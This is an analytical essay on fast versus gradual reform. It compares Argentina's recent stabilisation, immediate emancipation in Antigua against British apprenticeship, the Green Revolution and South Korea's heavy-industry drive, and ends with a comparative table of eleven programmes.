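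**Inflation** fell sharply and then stopped falling. Prices rose by 25.5 per cent in December 2023, after the devaluation, and by 31.5 per cent over all of 2025. In October 2026 they rose by 2.2 per cent, above the 1.9 per cent analysts had forecast, and annual inflation was 33.1 per cent (Lopez (2026), in *Argentina October Inflation Rises to 2.2%*). Core inflation that month was nevertheless the lowest since July 2025 (EconoTimes (2026), in *Argentina Inflation Tops Forecast as Core Rate Hits 15-Month Low*). Milei missed his promise, since the 24 months ended in December 2025.

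Poverty in Argentina rose from 41.7 per cent in the second half of 2023 to 52.9 per cent in the first half of 2024. It then fell to 28.2 per cent by the end of 2025 before rising to 32.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to official figures reported in El Litoral's *La pobreza creció en el primer semestre del año* (2026). Poverty rose in 2026 because average family income grew by 11.5 per cent while the cost of the basket of goods that defines poverty grew by 19.6 per cent (Xinhua's *Pobreza en Argentina aumentó al 32,3 % en el primer semestre* (2026)). Supporters tend to measure from the 2024 peak, which the devaluation helped to cause. Measured from the second half of 2023, when Milei took office, poverty is down by about 9 points. Even that may overstate the improvement, because the basket reflects spending habits from about twenty years ago and gives too little weight to rents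 and household bills, which have risen faster than most prices.

Argentina's output shrank by less than 2 per cent in 2024, a far milder slump than Poland's or Russia's, and grew by about 4 per cent in 2025. Argentina already had private firms, banks and commercial courts, so the government was correcting a market economy instead of building one. The job market has been weaker. Unemployment rose from 5.7 per cent at the end of 2023 to 7.9 per cent in early 2025, then fell to 6.6 per cent that autumn, and registered private employment was still lower than when Milei took office.

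Outside money has helped throughout. In April 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend Argentina $20 billion, on top of the more than $40 billion the country already owed it. In October 2025, as savers rushed to buy dollars before congressional elections, the US Treasury provided a $20 billion credit line and bought pesos itself. Milei's party won the elections. Without that help the peso might well have collapsed, as it did under Macri, so it is not yet clear whether the programme can survive a loss of confidence on its own.

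It is too early to say whether Argentina's inflation will fall to single figures, whether the country can repay the IMF without new loans, or whether the budget surplus will outlast Milei, who faces an election in October 2027. Earlier programmes show that results after three years can mislead. Poland's still looked poor in 1992, the third year of its reforms, with inflation above 40 per cent and more than one worker in eight unemployed. In Argentina, an earlier government fixed the peso at one to the dollar in 1991 and by 1994 had cut inflation from over 1,000 per cent a year to about 4 per cent. That system collapsed at the turn of 2001–02, with a default on the national debt and more than half the population in poverty.

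## Immediate abolition of slavery in Antigua

Supporters of shock therapy wanted speed because they thought slow reform would fail, but some British opponents of slavery had a different reason. They believed that slavery was a continuing crime and that every year of delay wronged the people still enslaved, whatever a slower plan might achieve. For a long time, most abolitionists rejected this view, known as immediatism. After Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, the leading campaigners expected slavery to fade away once planters could no longer buy captives from Africa. In the early 1820s, British colonies still held about 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in the Caribbean.

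### Heyrick's argument against gradual abolition

The gradualists wanted to improve the lives of enslaved people first and free them, or their children, later. In *Thoughts on the Necessity of Improving the Condition of the Slaves* (1823), the veteran campaigner Thomas Clarkson wrote of their "ultimate emancipation". Gradualists argued that slavery had left people unable to use freedom well, and compared sudden freedom to a banquet for a starving man, who might die from eating it. They also thought Parliament would never agree to immediate freedom, so campaigners who demanded it would get nothing. Slave owners predicted that freed people would stop working, loot the estates and massacre the whites.

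Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, argued against gradual abolition in her 1824 pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. If slavery had degraded people, she wrote, more slavery would not cure them, and nobody would want a man removed from a shark's jaws by degrees. She argued that freed people would be subject to the same criminal law as everyone else and would have less reason for revenge than they had while enslaved. She also thought moderation had gained nothing, because gradual plans angered the planters as much as immediate ones. Delay would weaken the campaign, she warned, because public anger is strongest when people first learn of a wrong and fades as they get used to it.

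Heyrick proposed a boycott of West Indian sugar. She claimed that it would work if one person in ten gave up sugar, and that British slavery could end within a few months. Many households joined boycotts in the 1820s, but her forecast failed. Ending slavery took an Act of Parliament, passed nine years after her pamphlet. By then tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans had risen in revolt, and electoral reform had weakened the planters' allies in the Commons. Heyrick had more success persuading other abolitionists, whose national society dropped "gradual" from its name in 1830.

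Heyrick's main historical example was the French colony of St Domingo, now Haiti, which freed about half a million people in 1793–94. She correctly pointed out that the notorious massacres there took place in 1791 and 1792, before emancipation. But she blamed the killings on quarrels among the planters, when enslaved people had launched the revolt themselves. She also reported that freed people went on working quietly on the plantations. Many did, but the authorities had ordered them to stay.

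### Six years of apprenticeship

In 1833 the government first planned to free enslaved people after twelve years of compulsory labour for their former owners. Abolitionists objected, and Parliament halved the term. The *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (Irish Statute Book) ended slavery on 1 August 1834 but made enslaved people aged six or over "apprenticed labourers". Field workers had to serve until August 1840 and everyone else until August 1838.

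A field apprentice owed the former owner up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week, or about 14,000 hours over six years. In return the owner supplied food, clothing and lodging, as under slavery. Owners could sell an apprentice's remaining time but could no longer flog anyone. Only special magistrates paid by the British government could punish apprentices.

Parliament said the delay would promote the "industry" of the freed people and give the colonies time to adapt their laws. It also granted the owners £20 million, roughly £25 for each person freed. The freed people received nothing, although Heyrick had argued that justice required compensating them first.

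### Why Antigua's planters chose immediate freedom

The Act allowed colonies to pass their own laws instead, and Antigua's planter-controlled legislature skipped apprenticeship. Bermuda did the same. At midnight on 31 July 1834, about 30,000 of Antigua's 37,000 people went from slavery to full legal freedom.

The fullest account comes from two American abolitionists, James Thome, the son of a Kentucky slaveholder, and Horace Kimball, the editor of an anti-slavery newspaper. The American Anti-Slavery Society sent them to the Caribbean in late 1836 to collect evidence for use at home. *Emancipation in the West Indies* (1838), their report, says that moral conviction had little to do with the planters' choice. At a meeting called to protest against abolition, the leader of the opposition, Samuel Baijer, said he had calculated that he could farm his estate at least a third more cheaply with free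 labour. Another planter agreed but thought it unwise to say so in public, in case Parliament heard and withheld the compensation. Antigua kept its claim, and the Irish Statute Book lists it among the nineteen colonies that shared the fund.

Nicholas Nugent, the speaker of the assembly, argued that apprenticeship would take away the owner's power to compel work and a quarter of the working time, while the owner went on supplying the same food and housing. He said it would also give the workers no wages to work for. Nugent expected Antigua's soil and climate to force freed people to seek work on the estates anyway.

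Antigua and its neighbours are a seriously flawed natural experiment. Antigua's planters chose immediate freedom because they expected to keep their workers, so immediate abolition happened on an island where it was likely to go smoothly.

### What visitors found in 1837

Two English Quakers, Joseph Sturge and Thomas Harvey, left Antigua on the day Thome and Kimball arrived. They wrote in *The West Indies in 1837* that they hoped their own inquiries had opened the way for the Americans. The two reports therefore confirm each other less strongly than they appear to. Both pairs were committed abolitionists, and they toured the same small island within months of each other.

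Thome and Kimball relied mostly on planters, officials, merchants and missionaries. Testimony from planters who had fought abolition is more convincing than praise from missionaries. But Thome and Kimball also said that it had become "disreputable to speak against emancipation" in Antigua, which would have given anyone who regretted it a reason to keep quiet.

The evidence on public order is the strongest because it doesn't depend only on opinions. Some white families sat up all night on 31 July 1834 expecting an attack, and several American ships had fled the harbour. The freed people spent that night and most of the next day in chapel. Under slavery the authorities had declared martial law every Christmas, but the governor did not declare it in 1834 and it did not return. Monthly police reports from September 1835 to January 1837 recorded few serious crimes.

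The other islands also avoided the massacres that planters had predicted, and Thome and Kimball found no insurrection in Jamaica under apprenticeship. But staged abolition had more trouble at the start. On nearby St Kitts, apprentices refused to work without pay in August 1834, and the governor declared martial law.

Work in Antigua resumed on the Monday after emancipation. On one estate the labourers stood in the field with their hoes and refused to start until they knew "what the bargain would be". They began as soon as the owner agreed terms. Several planters reported that people paid by the task finished in about half the usual time. Because the estates, crops and courts stayed the same, planters could see within days whether wages would bring people to work.

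Planters also saved money. On one estate, annual expenses fell from £1,371 in the last year of slavery to £822 in 1835, although another manager saw no change. Most of the saving came from no longer feeding everyone. Under slavery, owners had to maintain children, pregnant women and the old as well as workers. After 1834 the estates still supported people who were already infirm, but families had to support their children and anyone who fell ill later. So part of what planters counted as the efficiency of free labour was a cost they had shifted to the labourers.

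Labourers earned a shilling a day in local currency, or a little over 50 American cents for a five-day week. Thome and Kimball called this "extremely low". The planters had set the rate by a general understanding. Labourers also got a rent-free house, a small garden and medical care, but lost the house if they left the estate.

**Schooling** improved most clearly. Before 1834 children could not attend day school after the age of six, and one planter thought fewer than a tenth of adults knew the alphabet. By 1837 Thome and Kimball estimated at least 6,000 children were in daily lessons. But the schools were poor. Charles Thwaites, who supervised many of them, paid teachers three or four dollars a month, and most of the teachers had learned to read in Sunday or night school while still enslaved. In Barbados, by contrast, missionaries said planters gave them little more encouragement during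 apprenticeship than they had under slavery.

Sugar output is harder to judge because a hurricane struck in 1835 and droughts damaged the crops from that year into 1837. One estate still produced its largest crop ever in 1835. Land prices suggest that buyers were optimistic, since an estate that nobody would buy for £600 before emancipation later sold for £2,000.

### How apprenticeship worked, and why it ended early

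Thome and Kimball thought Barbados showed apprenticeship at its best and Jamaica at its worst. Even in Barbados, few planters claimed it was preparing anyone for freedom, and some admitted they were just getting as much work out of people as they could before apprenticeship ended. The special magistrates were poorly paid and often dined with the planters whose disputes they judged. A magistrate could punish an hour's absence by taking away a whole Saturday, the one full working day apprentices had to themselves.

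Apprentices could buy their way out of apprenticeship, at a price between 30 and 100 dollars in Barbados in 1837. They earned about a quarter of a dollar for a day's paid work on a Saturday, so someone who saved every cent of it would need 120 Saturdays, or more than two years, to pay the lowest price.

Sturge brought a young Jamaican apprentice, James Williams, back to England in 1837. Williams published an account of floggings and the treadmill in Jamaican workhouses, and an official inquiry on the island confirmed much of it. Abolitionists then organised petitions and public meetings across Britain against apprenticeship. In May 1838 the Commons voted by a majority of three to end apprenticeship at once, but the government soon had the decision reversed.

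By then the timetable was causing trouble, because domestic servants and craftsmen would go free on 1 August 1838 while field workers on the same estates had two more years to serve. Colonial governments feared that the field workers would refuse to serve them. They also resented a new British law that tightened supervision of the planters, and expected Parliament to act again if they did nothing. One after another, they decided to free everyone on 1 August 1838.

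### The timetable or the land?

By the early 1840s Jamaica's sugar crop was only about half its size in the decade before emancipation, while Antigua's had grown slightly. This contrast is weak evidence that immediate abolition worked better, because the crop also grew slightly in Barbados, which had used apprenticeship. The differences in output match the supply of land more closely than the speed of abolition.

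Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, explain that freed people in Antigua and Barbados had little choice but to work on the estates because planters owned and cultivated nearly all the land. In Jamaica, freed people could buy plots in the mountains or squat on abandoned plantations, and the number of small freeholds rose from about 2,100 in 1838 to more than 19,000 in 1845. For those families, a smaller sugar crop could be a sign of success, because they were growing their own food instead. Jamaica's later troubles also had other causes. Olivier (2018) links its poor economic performance to the planters' control of public investment, which lasted until 1866.

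When apprenticeship ended, wages rose sharply across the 14 colonies that Dippel and colleagues studied, but by 1848 they had fallen back to their earlier level. Planters had learned to use the law against their former slaves. They evicted tenants who left before the harvest was over, taxed small plots more heavily than large estates, and jailed people for trespassing on abandoned land.

Dippel and colleagues then followed wages and imprisonment up to 1913. They compared colonies where sugar survived with those where unsuitable land or hurricanes had destroyed it, because planters had caused neither. Where sugar collapsed entirely, planters lost power, wages rose by 20 per cent and the imprisonment rate fell by 53 per cent. Where sugar stayed dominant, as in Antigua, wages fell by 24 per cent. According to UCLA Anderson Review, labourers moved away from the estates least in Antigua, St Kitts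 and Barbados.

This research can't show whether immediate freedom was better than apprenticeship, because it begins in 1838 and treats Antigua as if emancipation had happened that year. It does show that planters kept a great deal of power after legal freedom, however quickly that freedom came. Under Antigua's own contract laws, a labourer who stayed away from work could go to prison, while an employer who broke an agreement faced a fine. Thome and Kimball wrote that no law unduly restrained the freed people. But they quoted a merchant, James Scotland, who said that in the first years planters had dragged labourers before magistrates for trivial faults, and that the magistrates were planters or their friends.

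St Kitts is a fairer comparison for Antigua than Jamaica, since it was also a small sugar island with little spare land. Its people waited four years longer for freedom, and its sugar estates didn't benefit from the delay. The economic case for immediate abolition in Antigua is therefore fairly modest. Immediate abolition brought freedom, wages and schools four years earlier, without the disorder gradualists had feared, but it didn't make labourers prosperous.

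### Who paid for the delay

Heyrick's strongest objection to gradualism was that relief should go first to those who had suffered most. The abolitionists' own proposals in Parliament in 1823 would have freed only children born later, so people who had spent their lives in slavery would have died in it. Apprenticeship was less extreme but had a similar effect on anyone who died before it ended. Even if only 2 in every 100 apprentices died each year, about 8 in 100 would have died before August 1838.

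Gradualists could reply that the delay helped to win the planters' consent. If a demand for immediate freedom had held up the Act by more than four years, enslaved people in most colonies would have been worse off. Nobody can rule that out, though the £20 million in compensation was probably the larger inducement.

The apprentices had no vote on that bargain, in Parliament or in the colonies. On 1 August 1834 the governor of Trinidad tried to explain the new system to a crowd outside Government House, many of them elderly. They shouted back in French, "Pas de six ans" ("Not six years").

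## The Green Revolution and South Korea's heavy industry drive

The Green Revolution and South Korea's drive to build heavy industry both largely achieved what their backers hoped. The Green Revolution rapidly spread high-yielding wheat, rice and other crops through Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s, and economists have estimated the cost of delaying it. South Korea began its drive in 1973.

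### The famine that *Famine 1975!* predicted

India's monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966. The wheat harvest fell from 12.3 to 10.4 million tons, and in 1966 the country imported about 10 million tons of grain, most of it American food aid. In 1967 William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* They predicted that within a decade the hungry countries would need more grain than the United States could spare, and they doubted that research could raise harvests in time. They wanted Washington to apply battlefield triage to food aid, and they listed India among the countries that aid could not save.

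In 1975 India harvested about 24 million tons of wheat and had no national famine. The forecast of famine was wrong but not foolish, given that a famine in Bangladesh killed hundreds of thousands of people in 1974 and India still had to import around 7 million tons of grain in 1975 after poor harvests.

### Shorter plants, and a small first step

Traditional wheat and rice are tall, so when farmers use a lot of fertiliser, the heads grow heavy and the stalks fall over. Breeders produced shorter plants with stiffer straw, which stay upright and put more of their energy into grain. Norman Borlaug, an American scientist, led the wheat work in Mexico with funding from the Rockefeller Foundation. The International Rice Research Institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960, bred the rice. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) reports that the institute's scientists made more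 than 2,500 crosses a year when India's whole national rice programme was making a few dozen. An early cross produced IR8, which the institute released in 1966.

Borlaug brought the first short wheat varieties to India in 1963. Indian scientists grew them on research stations that winter and then on farmers' land, where neighbours could compare them with the usual crop. Some officials objected to spending scarce foreign currency on fertiliser, and some scientists feared that a new disease could wipe out an imported variety. Chidambaram Subramaniam, the agriculture minister, overruled them. India bought 250 tons of Mexican seed in 1965 and 18,000 tons in 1966.

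The second purchase was enormous for the seed trade, but at about 100 kilograms a hectare it was enough to sow only 180,000 hectares, or between 1 and 2 per cent of India's wheat land. If the crop had failed, the country would have lost very little of its harvest.

The trials also revealed faults that breeders could fix. The Mexican wheat had red grain, but Indians preferred amber flour for their bread, so Indian breeders selected amber-grained lines and released them within a few years. IR8 cooked badly and suffered from pests, and the institute soon replaced it.

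India's 1968 wheat harvest reached 16.5 million tons, and some districts closed schools to store the grain in them. Farmers could save seed from the new varieties and sell the surplus to their neighbours, so the wheat spread without much help from officials. By 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal had planted nearly 10 million hectares of it. By 1977–78 it covered about two thirds of those countries' wheat land.

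### What a ten-year delay would have cost

Yields might have risen anyway as countries built roads and farmers bought machinery. Gollin and colleagues used data from 90 developing countries to address this problem in two steps.

They first compared crops within the same country and year, which largely removed the effects of droughts, new roads and other events that affect all of a country's crops. International centres released modern wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, sorghum in 1983 and cassava in 1984. Breeders did little work on minor crops such as buckwheat and taro. Before breeders released new varieties of a crop, its yields followed the same trend as those of other crops. Ten years after the release, yields were 9 per cent above that trend, and after forty years they were 75 per cent above it.

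The economists then looked at what each country grew in the early 1960s. Suppose new varieties raise wheat yields by 80 per cent over 45 years and do nothing for cassava. A country whose harvest was four fifths wheat and one fifth cassava gains 64 per cent, while a country with the opposite mix gains 16 per cent. Countries had chosen their crops without knowing what breeders would achieve, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment. On average, the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010, not counting further gains from farmers switching to the improved crops.

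Countries that mostly grew wheat, rice and maize had about the same income growth as others before 1965, but began to pull ahead roughly ten years later. From this gap, Gollin and colleagues calculated that delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have left incomes in the developing world 17 per cent lower in 2010, a loss of $1,273 a person, or $392 in the poorest countries. The lost output would have added up to $83 trillion, about a year's production for the whole world. The population would also have been 223 million larger, because the new crops lowered birth rates by more than they lowered death rates.

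The ten-year figure is a guess at how long commercial or national breeders would have taken to match the international centres' advances without them. Gollin and colleagues also estimated that incomes would have been about half as high if the Green Revolution had never happened, but they call that scenario somewhat implausible.

The estimates for yields are more reliable than those for income. Many rice-growing countries are in East and South-East Asia, where governments were also promoting manufactured exports by the 1970s. The sample includes South Korea, whose growth supporters of heavy industry also attribute to that policy. A regional boom with other causes could therefore inflate the estimated effect of the seeds on income. Such a boom is unlikely to explain all of the income gains, since they also appear in countries that specialised in wheat or maize.

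The Green Revolution also saved infants' lives. The economist Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) estimated how far modern crop varieties had spread around the birthplaces of more than 600,000 children in 37 developing countries. They found that the new crops reduced infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from about 18 per cent, with the largest gains among boys and poor households. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* puts this at 3 to 6 million infant deaths avoided each year by 2000. This total is less certain than the direction of the effect, because it applies results from 37 countries to well over 100 million births a year.

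### Wells, insecticide and the regions left out

The calculation of what a delay would have cost leaves out environmental damage. The new varieties needed reliable water, and farmers in north-west India drilled millions of wells to supply it. In Punjab they took up rice, which needs a lot of water and which few had grown there before, and from 1997 the state gave them free electricity for their pumps. Matthew Rodell and colleagues (2009) used satellite measurements of gravity to estimate that north-west India lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008. Each year Punjab pumps out more than one and a half times as much groundwater as rain and rivers replace. A one-season field trial can't reveal this kind of depletion. A single farmer can't solve it by using less, because the neighbours draw on the same water.

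Governments also subsidised insecticide, often with bad results. In Indonesia it killed the spiders that eat the brown planthopper, a rice pest, and the planthoppers multiplied. The government banned 57 insecticides from rice fields in 1986 and then phased out the subsidy, and harvests kept rising. In the Philippines, Agnes Rola and Prabhu Pingali (1993) found that farmers' health costs from spraying exceeded the value of the rice it saved.

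The gains were uneven too. Farmers with irrigation did best, and much of Africa depended on crops that breeders turned to late. Gordon McCord, one of von der Goltz's co-authors, told ScienceAlert that infant mortality in sub-Saharan Africa would be 31 per cent lower if modern varieties had spread there as they did in South Asia. Africa has since begun to catch up, and scattered evidence suggests that adoption there grew as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades.

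### South Korea's targets for the early 1980s

Park Chung-hee, the general who had ruled South Korea since a coup in 1961, wanted heavy industry mainly for defence. In 1969 President Nixon told Asian allies to take the main responsibility for defending themselves, and by early 1971 the United States had withdrawn about a third of its troops from South Korea. North Korea had a larger arms industry, and the South could barely make weapons. In October 1972 Park declared martial law and dissolved parliament, and a new constitution soon let him stay in office indefinitely.

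Park announced the drive in January 1973, and it covered steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Lee's *Industrial Policy* quotes Park's promise of $10 billion in annual exports by the early 1980s. Park also promised an income of $1,000 a person.

| Target | Deadline | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of $10 billion a year | Early 1980s | 1977 |
| National income of $1,000 a person | Early 1980s | 1977 |
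| Heavy industry to supply half of manufactured exports | 1980 | By 1983 |

The first two results are less impressive than they look. Exports had been growing by about 40 per cent a year for a decade and stood at $1.6 billion in 1972. To reach $10 billion by 1981, they needed to grow by only 22 per cent a year. Inflation also helped, since a dollar bought about a quarter less in 1977 than in 1973. Most exports in 1977 still came from textiles and other light industries that the drive did not favour. The target for heavy industry's share of exports is a better test of the drive. South Korea missed it by up to three years, whereas Soviet planners had set targets that their economy could not have met at all.

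### Cheap loans and foreign customers

Foreign lenders had already turned down some of Korea's plans. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) recounts that the World Bank refused to support a steel mill in 1969, concluding that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". The government later built the mill with Japanese money.

Park's main tool was credit. The state controlled the commercial banks, and about half of all domestic lending was "policy loans", with interest rates about 5 percentage points below normal. Firms needed government permission to borrow abroad, and the government guaranteed repayment of the loans it approved, so foreign banks charged low interest. Choi and Levchenko (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, collected the original contracts for 369 of these foreign loans to manufacturing firms between 1973 and 1979 from the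 national archives. Borrowers paid about 1 per cent interest after inflation. Many other firms had to borrow on the unofficial market, where lenders charged 30 to 40 per cent while inflation was below 15 per cent. Favoured firms also got tax holidays and paid little or no duty on imported machinery.

Cheap credit usually attracts firms that are better at pleasing officials than at making things. The Korean government used exports to tell these firms from productive ones. A firm that showed its bank an order from a foreign buyer could get a low-interest loan to fill it, so firms that sold more abroad could borrow more. Park reviewed the export figures with ministers and businessmen at regular meetings. Chinese officials had invented harvests in 1958 to satisfy their superiors, but Korean managers could not invent export sales in the same way because foreign buyers had to pay for the goods.

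The test was imperfect because a company could sell abroad at a loss and make up the difference by overcharging Koreans. The government also rescued firms it considered important. When the oil crisis of 1973 ruined the market for tankers, buyers refused three that Hyundai had built. Hyundai used them to start its own shipping line, and the government helped by reserving oil cargoes for Korean ships. Hyundai's shipyard survived and became the largest in the world, so in this case it was right to continue despite the refused tankers.

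### How much of the growth came from the drive?

Lane compared the chosen industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. The two groups grew at similar rates before 1973. After that, the chosen industries' output was on average 128 per cent higher than expected from the comparison, output per worker was about 17 per cent higher, and prices were nearly 10 per cent lower. When industries are grouped more broadly, the output effect falls to roughly 77 per cent. The advantage lasted after the government withdrew most of its support in 1979. Industries that bought steel, chemicals and other inputs from the chosen industries also grew faster, while those that supplied the chosen industries gained little.

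Planners had copied their list of industries largely from Japan, so they may have picked ones that were about to grow in Korea anyway. Lane tested this by comparing Korea with other countries at a similar level of development. Korea was 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than they were to become a competitive exporter of a given heavy-industry product. This makes it less plausible that the planners just chose luckily, but Lane did not calculate what the drive cost or what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

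Choi and Levchenko followed individual firms for much longer. The government had concentrated its support in nine areas of the south-east, far from the North Korean border. Choi and Levchenko compared the difference in growth between heavy-industry firms and other firms in those areas with the same difference in the rest of the country. This removes the effect of advantages shared by all south-eastern firms, such as a nearby port, or by all steelmakers. They included only firms that existed before the drive, since strong new firms might have moved to the favoured areas.

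Firms that received twice as much subsidised credit in the 1970s grew by an extra 8.3 percentage points in total between 1982 and 2009, or about 0.3 points a year. Choi and Levchenko attribute this to learning. A young shipbuilder, for example, improves by building ships, but it can't borrow enough to build many until it has improved. They use a model of the economy based on this idea to estimate that people in South Korea would have been 3 to 4 per cent worse off without the drive.

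That is a worthwhile gain, but small compared with the rise in Korean incomes over those decades. It also depends on the loans having caused the later growth. Park came from the south-east, and so did the three presidents who governed from September 1980 to February 1998. If they kept favouring heavy industry there in particular, their policies caused part of the effect.

Lee, who studied the drive with Minho Kim and Yongseok Shin, is less positive. Output and output per worker rose in the favoured industries and regions, but too much of the money went to the chaebol, the family-controlled business groups, whose divisions propped one another up. As a result, overall productivity, which counts capital as well as labour, did not rise significantly. The misuse of resources eased after 1979 but was still worse than before the drive.

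Taiwan, also a dictatorship at the time, is the closest comparison for a more cautious path. Its government also built a steel mill and a shipyard in the 1970s, but left more of the economy to small firms and borrowed much less. Taiwan grew about as fast as South Korea that decade, with lower inflation.

### Repression, debt and the crisis of 1979–80

Park's government jailed critics and in 1975 hanged eight men on fabricated charges of plotting for the Communists. A December 1971 law let the government ban strikes and collective bargaining. Wages still rose quickly, but factory workers often worked more than 50 hours a week and could do little about dangerous conditions. Neither evaluation of the drive's long-run benefits measures any of these harms.

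Foreign debt grew from about $4 billion in 1973 to about $27 billion in 1980. By the late 1970s several groups had built machinery plants with far more capacity than their customers needed, and inflation was rising. In April 1979 the government postponed some heavy-industry projects and tightened credit, so the correction began while Park was still in power.

It came too late to prevent a crisis. In August 1979 women from a bankrupt wig factory were protesting at the opposition party's headquarters when police stormed the building to remove them, and one of the women died. Riots followed in two south-eastern industrial cities in October, and on 26 October Park's intelligence chief shot him dead. In 1980 the economy shrank for the first time since the Korean War. Higher oil prices and a ruined rice harvest contributed, but the new military government blamed Park's policies and dismantled most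 of the special support.

### Why these programmes did better

The obvious explanation for why India and South Korea fared better than China and Tanzania is their use of trials, outside tests and voluntary adoption. India grew the new wheat on a small fraction of its land before relying on it, while China reorganised its farms in a few months. Korean firms had to satisfy foreigners whom their government could not threaten. Indian farmers could try the new seed on one strip of land and return to the old kind after a bad season, whereas Tanzanian villagers could not go back once officials had burned their houses.

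South Korea's Green Revolution supports the point about choice. In the early 1970s scientists used IR8 to breed a high-yielding rice called Tongil, and Park's officials pressed farmers to plant it, in some places destroying seedbeds of other varieties. Tongil gave record harvests, and by 1978 it covered about three quarters of the country's rice land, but disease damaged the crop that year. Tongil also tolerated cold badly, and a cold summer in 1980 helped cut the rice harvest by about a third. If farmers had been free to choose, they would probably have kept more of the hardier varieties. South Korea could afford to import rice, so nobody starved, and farmers abandoned Tongil over the following decade.

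The explanation fits the heavy industry drive less well. Korea ran no small trials before it built its shipyards and petrochemical plants. It copied industries that already worked in Japan, but Soviet planners had also copied American steelworks, so copying alone doesn't explain the different results. Nor was knowing about failures enough to change policy, since Soviet leaders knew in 1932 that peasants were starving and kept taking their grain. Because Korea's government needed foreign loans and customers, ignoring bad results had consequences for it that Stalin did not face.

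Another, simpler explanation is how the factories were financed. Stalin and Mao used grain from the villages, so mistakes in the plan could become famines. Park borrowed the money abroad, and for much of the 1970s his government paid farmers more for rice than it charged people in the cities. When the plans for heavy machinery went wrong, South Korea was left with debts and idle factories.

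## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Eleven of the attempts to speed up change made a definite promise and left enough of a record to compare with something slower:

| Programme | Promise and deadline | Outcome | Slower comparison | Could people see and undo errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Communists, 1929–33 | A slump and a brief Nazi government would bring revolution; no date | The Nazis destroyed the party and ruled for twelve years | Sweden's Social Democrats took office in 1932 and kept it for decades | The Comintern changed course in 1935, too late for Germany |
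| Soviet crash industrialisation | Double national income and raise consumption by two thirds by 1933 | Very fast industrial growth; 5 to 10.8 million famine deaths | Keeping the NEP: estimates run from slightly less output to far more | Stalin knew of the famine and kept taking grain |
| Soviet programme of 1961 | Communism "in the main" by 1980 | Output per head still about a third of America's | Finland and Japan caught up without central planning | The gap was visible, but the dates stayed until 1986 |
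| Great Leap Forward | Overtake Britain in 15 years, later in far less | Most estimates between 16.5 and 45 million deaths | Farm output grew almost 4% a year from 1953 to 1957 | False reports hid the errors until 1960 |
| Tanzania's villages | Everyone in villages by 1976, with better farming and services | More schooling, but no farm surplus | Kenya expanded schooling without moving people | Officials counted people moved, and families could not easily go back |
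| Poland, 1990 | Output down only 3% and inflation under control within months | Output down 12%, then decades of growth | Slovenia went slowly and is richer, but started richer | Yes, through monthly figures and elections |
| Russia, 1992 | Living standards improving by autumn 1992 | Output about 40% lower by 1998 | China freed prices in stages, from a very different start | Errors were obvious, but giving away firms was hard to undo |
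| Argentina, from 2023 | End inflation in 18 to 24 months | Annual inflation down from 211% to 33% | Macri's gradual programme collapsed in 2018 | Yes, though new debts remain |
| Antigua, 1834 | Freedom at once, with cheaper labour and no disorder | Order, wages and schools, but lasting poverty | St Kitts waited four years and gained nothing from it | Results were clear within days; freedom was meant to be permanent |
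| Green Revolution | Bigger harvests in time to prevent famine; no single date | Food-crop yields 44% higher by 2010 | A ten-year delay would have cut incomes by an estimated 17% | Farmers could return to old seed, but not refill the groundwater |
| South Korea's heavy industry | $10 billion of exports by the early 1980s | Reached in 1977, with heavy debts and repression | Taiwan grew about as fast in that decade | Export orders exposed weak firms, and cuts began in 1979 |

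Meeting a deadline was a poor predictor of whether people benefited. Tanzania had most of its rural population in registered villages within months of the target date, but communal farming still failed. Poland missed nearly every figure in its forecast for 1990 but later became prosperous.

The method of speeding up change doesn't separate the successes from the failures either. The Great Leap and South Korea's shipyards were both crash programmes, but only the shipyards succeeded. Antigua and Russia both lifted old restraints in a single step, also with different results. Among these cases, only the crisis strategy has no successes. The Bolsheviks took power during a collapse in 1917, but the First World War had caused it.

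### How haste went wrong

In both China and the Soviet Union, a spell of fast growth persuaded leaders that their original timetables were too slow. Chinese leaders cut the time for overtaking Britain from fifteen years to a few, and Soviet planners raised steel targets that were already out of reach. Shortening a timetable isn't always a mistake, though. India bought 72 times as much Mexican wheat seed in 1966 as in 1965, and Britain's colonies ended apprenticeship two years early without the disorder planters had feared. By the autumn of 1958, China's leaders were relying on reports of harvests that didn't exist, while Indian officials relied on a crop that farmers had already grown in front of their neighbours.

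Several governments and parties punished people who brought bad news. The German Communists expelled Levi, Stalin removed Bukharin and Rykov, and Mao put Peng Dehuai under house arrest. Tanzanian officials had less to fear, but they earned credit for moving people and none for reporting a poor harvest. In Russia in 1992, by contrast, newspapers and members of parliament described the collapse in detail, but their reports didn't help because the government couldn't stop the central bank from lending.

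Collectivisation, the communes and the Tanzanian villages each reached most of a country within a few years, leaving no large untouched region to serve as a comparison or to supply food if the new system failed. India first planted the Mexican seed on only a small part of its wheat land. Being able to reverse a change isn't always good, though. Abolition in Antigua was sudden, covered the whole island and left no legal way to reverse it, and freedom would have been worth very little if planters could have withdrawn it after a bad harvest.

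The people who suffered from a mistake often had no say in the plan. Villagers in Ukraine, Henan and Tanzania had none, and neither did Korean factory workers, though their wages at least rose. Polish and Argentine voters could remove their governments. But apprentices in the Caribbean had no vote, even though the reform that harmed them was slow, so this exclusion has more to do with who holds power than with how fast change happens.

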